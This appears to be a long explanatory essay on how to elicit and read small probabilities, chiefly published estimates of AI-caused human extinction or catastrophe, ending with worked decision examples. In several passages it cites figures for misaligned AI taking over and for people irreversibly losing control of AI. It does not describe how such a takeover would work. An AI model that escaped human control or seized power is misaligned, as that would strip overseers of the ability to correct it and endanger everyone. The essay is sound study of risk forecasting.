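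A line from 0 to 100 percent has the opposite fault, because it squeezes all the small probabilities together. On a 10-centimetre line, 1 percent is a millimetre from the end and 0.1 percent is a tenth of a millimetre from it. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale for medical experts with words near the numbers. Its designers added "(almost)" to the most extreme words to show where very small and very large probabilities belong. Their earlier studies found that people understood the words as intended, but this doesn't show that anyone could use the scale to tell 0.1 percent from 1 percent.

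### Comparing with known risks

During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that allergies to stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the correct figure is around 1 in 50,000.

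In this case, a comparison raised the answer at least fourteenfold and made it much more accurate. In the public survey, answers fell when people saw examples. Comparisons therefore seem to move answers toward the examples, whether the answers start above or below them. Karger says nobody knows whether comparisons improve accuracy on average.

Rodriguez could use the lightning figure because she knew something about both risks and could rank them. Lightning can help people grasp what 1 in 300,000 means, but it isn't evidence about extinction. Using a comparison as evidence is harder, because forecasters have to decide which past events resemble the one in question. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected possible reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how one interprets and combines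 them, they give a starting probability of human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is much more unusual than even the collapse of the Soviet Union, so classes such as animal extinctions are a poor fit.

Researchers can at least measure how much their examples influence answers by giving different people different lists. The institute's plan mentions a method from psychophysics, the study of how people judge sensations, in which respondents say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one. Half of the respondents could start with common events and work down, while the other half start with rare events and work up. If the two groups' final estimates are far apart, the starting point is influencing the answers.

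### Splitting an event into steps

A forecaster can also break the path to an event into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend drawing the steps as a tree, partly to keep people from dropping too quickly to tiny probabilities. They report no test of the method's accuracy with small probabilities.

The method can push the answer either way. Suppose a forecaster shades every step ten percentage points toward 50 percent.

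| Steps | True chance of each | True total | Stated chance of each | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 17% | 60% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 20% | 4% |

The same habit makes estimates too low for a long chain of likely steps and too high for a short chain of unlikely ones. Listing alternative routes to an event, by contrast, tends to raise the total estimate, as support theory predicts.

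The tournament asked about catastrophes that kill 10 percent of humanity and about extinction, which it counted as a fall to 5,000 people, or a loss of 99.99994 percent. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Morris's post, guesses that asking about several levels in between would greatly reduce estimates of extinction. He suspects that many forecasters had losses of 99 to 99.99 percent in mind, and even a 99.99 percent loss would leave about 800,000 people alive. Adding the intermediate questions would show whether he is right.

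### When the parts don't fit the whole

Some errors can be found without knowing the outcome. Suppose Nadia estimates the chance of human extinction by 2100, first from any cause and then broken down by main cause, with every possible extinction counted under exactly one cause.

| Main cause | Nadia's answer | Scaled to a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.8% | 0.44% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.5% | 0.28% |
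| Nuclear war | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Anything else | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| Sum of the rows | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Any cause, asked directly | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The rows should add up to her direct answer, but their sum is almost twice as high. She can raise her direct answer to 1.8 percent, shrink every row, or decide that she estimated one row carelessly. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any of these. Both figures may also be too high. If the excess comes from random error of the kind Costello and Watts describe, the probability behind her answers is only about 0.7 percent, although their model describes averages over many judgments, not one person's list.

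The check works only if the question lets each extinction count under only one cause. If an extinction could count under both AI and nuclear war, the total would only have to lie between the largest row and the sum of the rows, and Nadia's 1 percent would pass.

Pinsent suggests a gentler check: showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1 percent to extinction from biological causes and 0.8 percent to extinction from natural pandemics is implying that 80 percent of the biological risk is natural. The two answers are consistent, but many people would want to change them once they saw the implication. Karger and colleagues add checks across time and place. A person shouldn't give war a lower chance over the next three years than in any single one of those years, or a lower chance anywhere in the world than in any single region.

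Repeating a question in another form tests for a different kind of inconsistency. A researcher might ask for a percentage one week and "1 in X" a month later, or ask for the chance that humanity survives as well as the chance that it goes extinct. If the answers disagree, the result of averaging them depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of 5 percent and 1 in 15 million is 2.5 percent, while averaging their log odds gives about 1 in 17,000, so reporting both answers is more honest.

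Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy. If Nadia divided every number in the last column by a thousand, the numbers would fit together just as well. Similarly, AI is a plausible share of the total in both of the public's sets of medians, so checking the parts against the whole can't show which set is closer to the truth.

Paying participants also can't easily solve the problem when the outcome is decades away. The tournament paid them partly for predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. Karger describes a study of 1,500 members of the public in which some people were paid for predicting superforecasters' answers. On short-run questions, they did about as well as people paid for accuracy and better than people with no incentive. But if the percentage format inflates everyone's answers, this method rewards participants for predicting the inflated number.

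### Worlds where the true probability is known

In its 2023 plan, the institute proposes to measure how well top forecasters with good incentives can compare tiny probabilities. Researchers would test whether the forecasters contradict themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth.

In such a test, researchers might save a strategy game at turn 100 and have computer players finish it 100,000 times, with different random numbers each time. If a particular empire collapses by turn 150 in 1,000 of those runs, its chance of collapse is 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 to 1.06 percent. The researchers then show forecasters the saved position and randomly assign each person a way of answering. If a forecaster says 5 percent, the researchers can tell from that single question that the answer is five times too high, whereas with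 real-world events they would need hundreds of outcomes.

Rarer events take more computing. At 1 in 10,000, the same 100,000 runs would contain about ten collapses, and the interval would stretch from roughly 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400. Forecasters also need to see everything that stays the same from run to run. If part of the map is hidden, their best answer is an average over all the positions that would look the same to them, which may be 5 percent even when the true figure for the saved game is 1 percent.

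According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the institute already uses a game of this kind, Freeciv, to study whether AI models can predict the effects of changing one thing in a saved game. Freeciv is a free version of the strategy game Civilization. The study isn't about small probabilities, but replaying the same saved games could supply them.

A format that works in a game may still fail on questions about extinction, where nobody knows the rules. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that a century of research has found training in one subject hard to transfer to another. In the interview, Karger suggests moving toward extinction questions gradually. Researchers could first ask about death rates they can look up, such as those for lightning or falling fridges, and then ask how likely a random person will be to die from lightning fifty years from now. Past rates would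 still be relevant, but forecasters would also have to judge how technology might change the future rate.

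## Reading a single-digit estimate of AI catastrophe

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. The experts' odds are about eight times the superforecasters', a larger ratio than between 5 and 1 percent. The century happens only once, so we can't measure how often extinction would occur, but we can check what each number refers to and how well the people who gave it have done on questions that have since resolved.

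### Different events under one name

Published estimates of "AI catastrophe" cover outcomes from a million deaths to human extinction, over periods from three years to the entire future.

| Year | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | 29 AI experts | Same | 2100 | 3% |
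| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| 2023 | Sceptics in a group of 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2023 | Worried members of the same group | Same | 2100 | 20% |
| 2026 | Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| 2026 | Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | Same | 2100 | 10% |
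| 2026 | 272 experts | AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm | Five years | 20% |

The definition of the outcome can affect an estimate as much as the choice of forecasters. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity. Superforecasters put that risk at 2.13 percent by 2100, which is 5.6 times their estimate for extinction. Comparing one group's figure for catastrophe with another group's figure for extinction can make groups that agree appear to disagree, or hide a real disagreement.

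The group of 22 comes from a follow-up project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions, resolving by 2030, that would most change their minds. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, and the worried participants were all domain experts. Because the institute selected people who disagreed, the estimates of 0.12 and 20 percent show how far apart informed people can be, but not how many hold each view.

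Skilled forecasters don't always give low numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this doesn't directly contradict the 0.38 percent estimate for extinction. The paper also uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios, but that figure applies only if developers race at full speed.

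The newest of the large panels also gives estimates that depend on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave between May 19 and June 10, 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one. By 2050, the figures are 1 percent and 5 percent. The panel's median is 10 percent only for 2100 in the rapid scenario.

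The survey of 272 experts, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an outcome counted if it caused over a million deaths, losses above 100 billion dollars, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the one-in-five estimate more narrowly, as covering harm that could kill millions. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be at least 85 percent. They overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but it is still far from anything the 2022 tournament measured.

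### What the wording did to researchers' answers

The largest sample is the 2,778 AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in October 2023. Different researchers saw different versions of the extinction question.

In the general version, researchers estimated how likely AI progress is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The question set no deadline, so researchers could count a catastrophe in the year 2500. Another version covered only the next 100 years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its mean as 14.4 percent. Either the researchers think nearly all the risk falls within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

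A third version named the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI. That is a narrower event, because AI could also cause extinction while under someone's control. The answers should therefore have been no higher than for the general version, but the median was 10 percent, twice as high. Naming a route to the outcome seems to have made it look likelier, as support theory would predict. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves.

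Researchers also answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effects would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The 38 percent is a share of researchers, and their estimates assume that such AI exists. It is easy to misread as the risk itself or as the share of researchers who think AI will kill everyone.

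The choice of respondents can affect the estimate more than all of these factors. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, which used a slightly altered version of the general question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend such an event are more worried than most, and a milder form of the same selection may affect surveys of experts. Only about 17 percent of the researchers invited to the 2022 AI Impacts survey replied.

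### The argument of September 2026

Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent.

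Other figures soon circulated beside Hubinger's, although few of them answered the same question.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
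| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, no period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Nanda's figure comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Irving's and Williams's figures come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

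Hubinger's 10 percent covers only the coming decade, while the 2022 experts' 3 percent covers the 78 years to 2100, so the two estimates are much further apart than they look. Spread evenly, the experts' 3 percent is about 0.4 percent per decade, and Hubinger's rate is more than 25 times as high. If his 10 percent applied to every decade until 2100, the total would exceed 50 percent. Neither Hubinger nor the experts necessarily think the risk is spread evenly, but a reader who sees the percentages without their periods would miss a difference of this size.

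Some of the most serious warnings came without a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. A reader can't tell whether "meaningful" is 2 percent or 30 percent. "Over 10 percent" is also imprecise, since it covers both 11 percent and 60 percent. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. If so, it would be a mistake to treat one person's 10 percent and another's 5 percent as a disagreement about frequencies.

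### Medians that few people believe

A median can hide wide disagreement. Among the 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was roughly 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and a few people entered exactly zero. The 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two much lower answers.

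The experts' answers range so widely that their median depends heavily on who took part. If 29 people are drawn at random from a population whose answers are spread evenly between 0.1 and 100 percent on that scale, their median will typically be around 3 percent, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 11 percent. So even if every participant had a perfectly considered opinion, the tournament could not have shown whether the typical AI expert puts the probability at 1, 3 or 10 percent.

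The AI researchers' median has much less of this random error because 1,321 people answered, but they disagreed just as widely. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

Answers also cluster on round numbers. The researchers' medians were 5 and 10 percent, the LEAP experts' were 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, and two of the best-known statements of September 2026 used 10 percent as a threshold. Some of this is ordinary rounding, but people may also copy one another. The 2022 tournament's briefing for participants on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5 percent, so a participant with no firm view had an obvious number to stay close to.

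Kauk found a purer case of the same thing by asking 241 language models the researchers' general question. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls. More expensive models gave higher estimates, about 13 percent at the top of the price range against 7 percent at the bottom, and Kauk leaves open whether greater capability is part of the reason. Because the 241 models were trained on much the same text, their answers are closer to one extra opinion than to 241, and that opinion is partly a summary of the surveys already described.

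### Scoring the 2022 tournament

The tournament also asked short-run questions, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that chance could explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

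Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
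| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected 4.50 and experts 3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected slower change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. That may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so close.

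#### What one gold medal shows

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, so the result favours the experts by about 3.7 to 1. An observer who started with even odds on which group was the better guide to AI should now put a 79 percent probability on the experts.

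It is weak evidence about calibration, however. An event with a true probability of 2.3 percent happens about once in 43 questions, and people remember the Olympiad question because of how it turned out. If each of the 38 resolved questions had included one possible outcome with that probability, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have had a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one of them happen. By the formula used earlier for 1 and 5 percent, testing whether such events happen 2.3 or 8.6 percent of the time would take about 200 questions at each level.

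The four AI questions together favour the experts, but how strongly depends on how closely the questions are related. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, and the superforecasters' numbers would give all four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 32,000. But the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models helped to decide all four. If that alone had decided them, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3 percent, and the evidence for the experts would be nearer 3 to 1. We can't tell from four related outcomes where the true ratio lies between these extremes, but they do make it hard to believe that the superforecasters understood how fast AI was moving.

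#### Accuracy and alarm

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the accuracy scores give no reason to favor either the low estimates or the high ones.

The test could easily have missed a modest link, though. Suppose better forecasters do give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.3 between lasting skill and estimate, but only 30 percent of the variation in scores on these 38 questions reflects that skill. The observed correlation would then average about −0.16, and a test with 169 people would miss it more than 40 percent of the time.

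More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Who underestimated AI, and about what

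Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also reports his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than those of most of the LEAP panel, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

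The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, found by its AI agents. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

Forecasts of fast progress were not always right either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored *AI 2027*, their own scenario of a very rapid rise to superintelligence. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which later data raised to about 75 percent. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

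The people who misjudged what AI could do on tests were largely right about how much the wider economy would change. That result is directly relevant to forecasts of catastrophe. Test scores depend mostly on the models, but a catastrophe, like a change in GDP, also depends on where people use them and what they do when something goes wrong.

### Pace is one step, catastrophe another

For extinction from advanced AI to happen by 2100, someone has to build such AI in time, and then it has to lead to extinction. Ignoring the small risk from weaker systems, the probability is

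P(extinction) = P(advanced AI in time) × P(extinction if there is advanced AI in time).

The benchmark questions test only the first factor. A forecaster who gave advanced AI a 20 percent chance of arriving in time, and is now certain it will, should multiply their risk estimate by five. But the second factor could still be anything from one in a million to one half.

The tournament's organisers collected evidence on how much each factor contributes to the disagreement. In a later survey, they asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Only some participants replied, so the survey's medians without that assumption differ slightly from the tournament's.

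| | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' odds compared with superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 times |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 times |

If superforecasters and experts agreed about AGI by 2070, the gap between their estimates would shrink by only about a sixth, measured in log odds. By their own numbers, superforecasters would raise their estimate to only 1 percent if they were certain AGI was coming. The expert figures come from just over 20 people, and the follow-up question didn't limit extinction to AI. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once advanced AI exists, which no resolved question has tested.

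The superforecasters' arguments support the same conclusion. Several teams stressed how hard it would be to reduce humanity to 5,000 people. About two million people live in the Sahara, and an AI would gain little by hunting down isolated tribes. If this argument is sound, it applies equally to AI that arrives in 2030 or in 2070. It is also specific to extinction. On the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage in a single event by 2050 at 70 percent, higher than the experts' 62 percent. Superforecasters evidently don't dismiss harm from AI, but disagree with the experts about the most extreme outcomes.

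Pace still affects the second factor to some extent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed, in their written reasons, that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Suppose an expert accepts the panel's median figures for 2100, 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress, and considers only these two cases. If the chance of rapid progress goes from 30 to 90 percent, the expert's overall estimate rises from 4.4 to 9.2 percent. News about pace can double such an estimate, but it can't raise one from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

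### Why 3 percent may be too high

The general tendency to overpredict rare events and the percentage format may both have raised the experts' 3 percent estimate. Nobody has shown that experts would lower their answers as much as the public did when the questionnaire changed, but experts can also answer inconsistently, as the researchers did when they gave a higher probability to a narrower event than to the broader one that included it.

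The choice of experts may have raised their median further. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of studying it. In addition, about 42 percent of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

Karger and colleagues also observe that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The paper suggests that people look for evidence confirming their views more freely when no outcome will embarrass them. That may be right, but an unbiased forecaster who expects the danger to come from systems that don't yet exist would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

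Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088 percent. This is weaker support for low estimates than it seems, because superforecasters did better on the measure mainly by being good at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them know.

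### Why 0.38 percent may be too low

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within months. Predicting little change usually works well on such questions, as the no-change rule did in the 2022 tournament. After hundreds of them, a person can learn that alarming possibilities rarely come about, which is correct for those questions but may not apply to a technology without a comparable history. One superforecaster recalled that many of the others had taken recent AI progress for the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, so they applied the wrong base rate.

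A low estimate also requires more confidence than it appears to. Suppose a forecaster gives some weight w to the possibility that the risk is really 3 percent, as the experts say. The forecaster's total must then be at least 3w percent, even if the risk is otherwise zero. Someone who says 0.38 percent can therefore give the experts' view a weight of at most 0.38/3, or about 13 percent. The worried group in the follow-up project estimated 20 percent. If that is treated as a figure for extinction, the same forecaster can give it a weight of at most about 2 percent.

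The forecasting record doesn't seem to justify giving the experts so little weight. The two groups were equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI. A superforecaster could reply that the experts' 3 percent is inflated, and that an expert used to small probabilities would say 0.5 percent. The limit on the weight given to the experts would then rise to 76 percent, and the objection would be much weaker. How much superforecasters should defer to the experts therefore depends on whether the experts' percentages can be taken literally.

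The true probability may also lie between the two groups' estimates of 0.38 percent and 3 percent. Weighting the groups equally gives 1.7 percent if one averages the probabilities and 1.1 percent if one averages the log odds, though the second digit of each figure is not meaningful. Current evidence gives no strong reason to lean far toward either group, so a figure between 1 and 2 percent is a reasonable summary of the 2022 tournament. But that figure is a compromise between two disputed estimates made before the recent advances in AI.

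### How much of the number to keep

The least secure part of a single-digit estimate is its order of magnitude, which people usually want to rely on. Expert medians for outcomes near extinction have stayed between about 2 and 10 percent across different samples and years, which is somewhat reassuring. But these surveys all asked for percentages, and respondents could read earlier results. A published estimate of 3 percent is good evidence that many informed people think the risk is far from negligible, but poor evidence that the risk is 3 percent rather than 1 or 10. The superforecasters' answers show that a few tenths of a percent is also defensible.

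Rankings are more reliable than the estimates themselves, because an error that inflates every answer by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent from AI and 0.074 percent from nuclear war. Experts disagreed with them about the size of the AI risk but also ranked it above nuclear war, and AI remained a large share of the public's total when the question format changed. The ranking depends on the outcome, however. For the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity, superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance and AI 2.13 percent. On the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about 67 percent of all such catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 percent if it is slow.

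Comparisons between conditions are useful for the same reason. If the same experts put the risk at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress, the same habits probably distort both answers. If the distortion multiplies both by the same amount, the second risk is still five times the first. If it adds a fixed amount to each, such as one percentage point, the undistorted figures would be 1 and 9 percent, a ratio of nine. Rapid progress is riskier in both cases, so people who disagree about the level of risk can still agree that faster progress increases it.

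Changes over time are harder to interpret. An expert median of 3 percent in 2022 and one of 10 percent in 2026 don't show that concern has tripled, because the later figure covers a less extreme outcome, is conditional on rapid progress and comes from different people. Measuring a trend requires asking the same people the same question again. LEAP can do this, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one such comparison. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought it most likely that AI would be "the technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters' most common answer moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century. Both groups now expect AI to matter more than they did at the panel's start, but the question covers benefits as well as harm.

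## Deciding what to do when a risk may be 1 or 5 percent

Farah runs a hospital and can rent a backup generator for the winter for 30,000 dollars. A long power cut would cost the hospital 1 million dollars without the generator and nothing with it. Like the harbour master in the opening example, she has to weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it would prevent. If the chance of the loss is p, a precaution that costs C and fully prevents a loss L is worth taking when

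p > C/L.

Farah's threshold is 30,000/1,000,000, or 3 percent, so she should do without the generator if the chance is 1 percent and rent it if the chance is 5 percent. But if a cut would cost 30 million dollars, the threshold drops to 0.1 percent, and she should rent it whether the chance is 1 or 5 percent.

The same arithmetic gives the value of finding out which estimate is right. Suppose Farah thinks 1 and 5 percent are equally likely to be correct. With 1 million dollars at stake, her expected cost is 30,000 dollars whether she rents or not. If an engineer could tell her the true figure, she would rent only if it was 5 percent. She would pay 30,000 dollars in that case and lose 10,000 on average in the other. Her expected cost would fall to 20,000 dollars, so the engineer's answer is worth up to 10,000 dollars to her. With 30 million at stake, the answer is worth nothing, because she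 would rent at either probability.

Few precautions work perfectly. If the generator fails to start half the time, it prevents only half the loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 6 percent. Farah should then go without it, because 1 percent and 5 percent are both below the threshold.

When many lives are at stake, the threshold for acting is often far below 1 percent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. At that value, and ignoring growth and interest, spending 1 percent of GDP a year for twenty years pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. That is a fifth of a 1 percent risk or a twenty-fifth of a 5 percent risk. It may be harder to judge whether the money can achieve that reduction than whether the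 risk is 1 or 5 percent.

In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers the opposite choice, accepting a one-time chance that AI kills everyone in return for much faster growth. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the cutoff for acceptable risk is 33 percent. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster than that, the cutoff falls to 2 percent or less, but it rises to about 25 percent if AI would also halve death rates. People who agree on the probability can still disagree about the decision, and the difference between 1 and 5 percent matters only to those with a cutoff near 2 percent.

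### Evenly split between two numbers

If Farah can't find out which estimate is right, she should use their average, 3 percent, rather than their geometric mean, √(1 × 5), or about 2.2 percent. Averaging the log odds gives nearly the same result as the geometric mean. The difference matters if the rent is 25,000 dollars, because the threshold is then 2.5 percent, between the two.

If 1,000 hospitals were in Farah's position, half with a true risk of 1 percent and half with 5 percent, they could expect 5 + 25 = 30 power cuts, costing 30 million dollars. Renting for all of them would cost 25 million. An adviser who used the geometric mean of the two risks would expect only about 22 million in losses and tell every hospital not to rent.

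Averaging log odds can still be a good way to combine forecasts from people who know different things. Averaging probabilities is clearly right in the case described in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, where someone has several models and believes one is roughly correct but doesn't know which. A reader of the essay simulated a different case, in which experts look at the same developing situation at different times. Averaging log odds did better there because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later and knew more.

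An ordinary average of forecasts can be absurd because it gives everyone equal weight. Suppose nine people give a lottery ticket a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Anyone who knows how lotteries work would give the tenth person's estimate almost no weight.

Farah therefore needs to find out why the two engineers' estimates differ. If one believes that the power company has repaired a faulty line and the other believes it hasn't, only one of them is right, and she should average their estimates. If each has noticed a separate reason why a power cut is unlikely, she should combine the reasons, and the result may be lower than either estimate.

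### When the risk comes back every year

Over many years, averaging the two possible rates first understates the chance of survival. Suppose a wooden church has a fixed chance of burning down each year, either 1 percent or 5 percent, and nobody knows which. The chance that it survives 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, at the lower rate and 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, at the higher one. The average of these two chances is 59 percent, whereas a flat 3 percent a year would give 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent.

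| Years | Chance of a fire, if the rate is 1% or 5% | Chance of a fire at a flat 3% | Chance in the following year, after no fire so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 14% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 41% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 66% | 78% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 81% | 95% | 1.1% |

The flat 3 percent rate is wrong because it leaves out what people learn from years without a fire. Twenty such years in a row are 2.3 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1 percent than if it is 5 percent, so the chance of a fire in the next year is now below 3 percent. The flat rate would be correct if the risk switched at random between 1 and 5 percent each year, because people would then learn nothing about the next year from the years before it.

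How much this matters depends on whether the loss can happen more than once. A hospital can lose 1 million dollars in every power cut, and the expected number of cuts over 20 years is 0.6 on either calculation, so 3 percent is still the right figure for pricing a generator that lasts that long. But the church can burn down only once, so the flat 3 percent rate would overstate the average loss that sprinklers would prevent over their 20-year life, giving 46 percent of the church's value instead of 41 percent.

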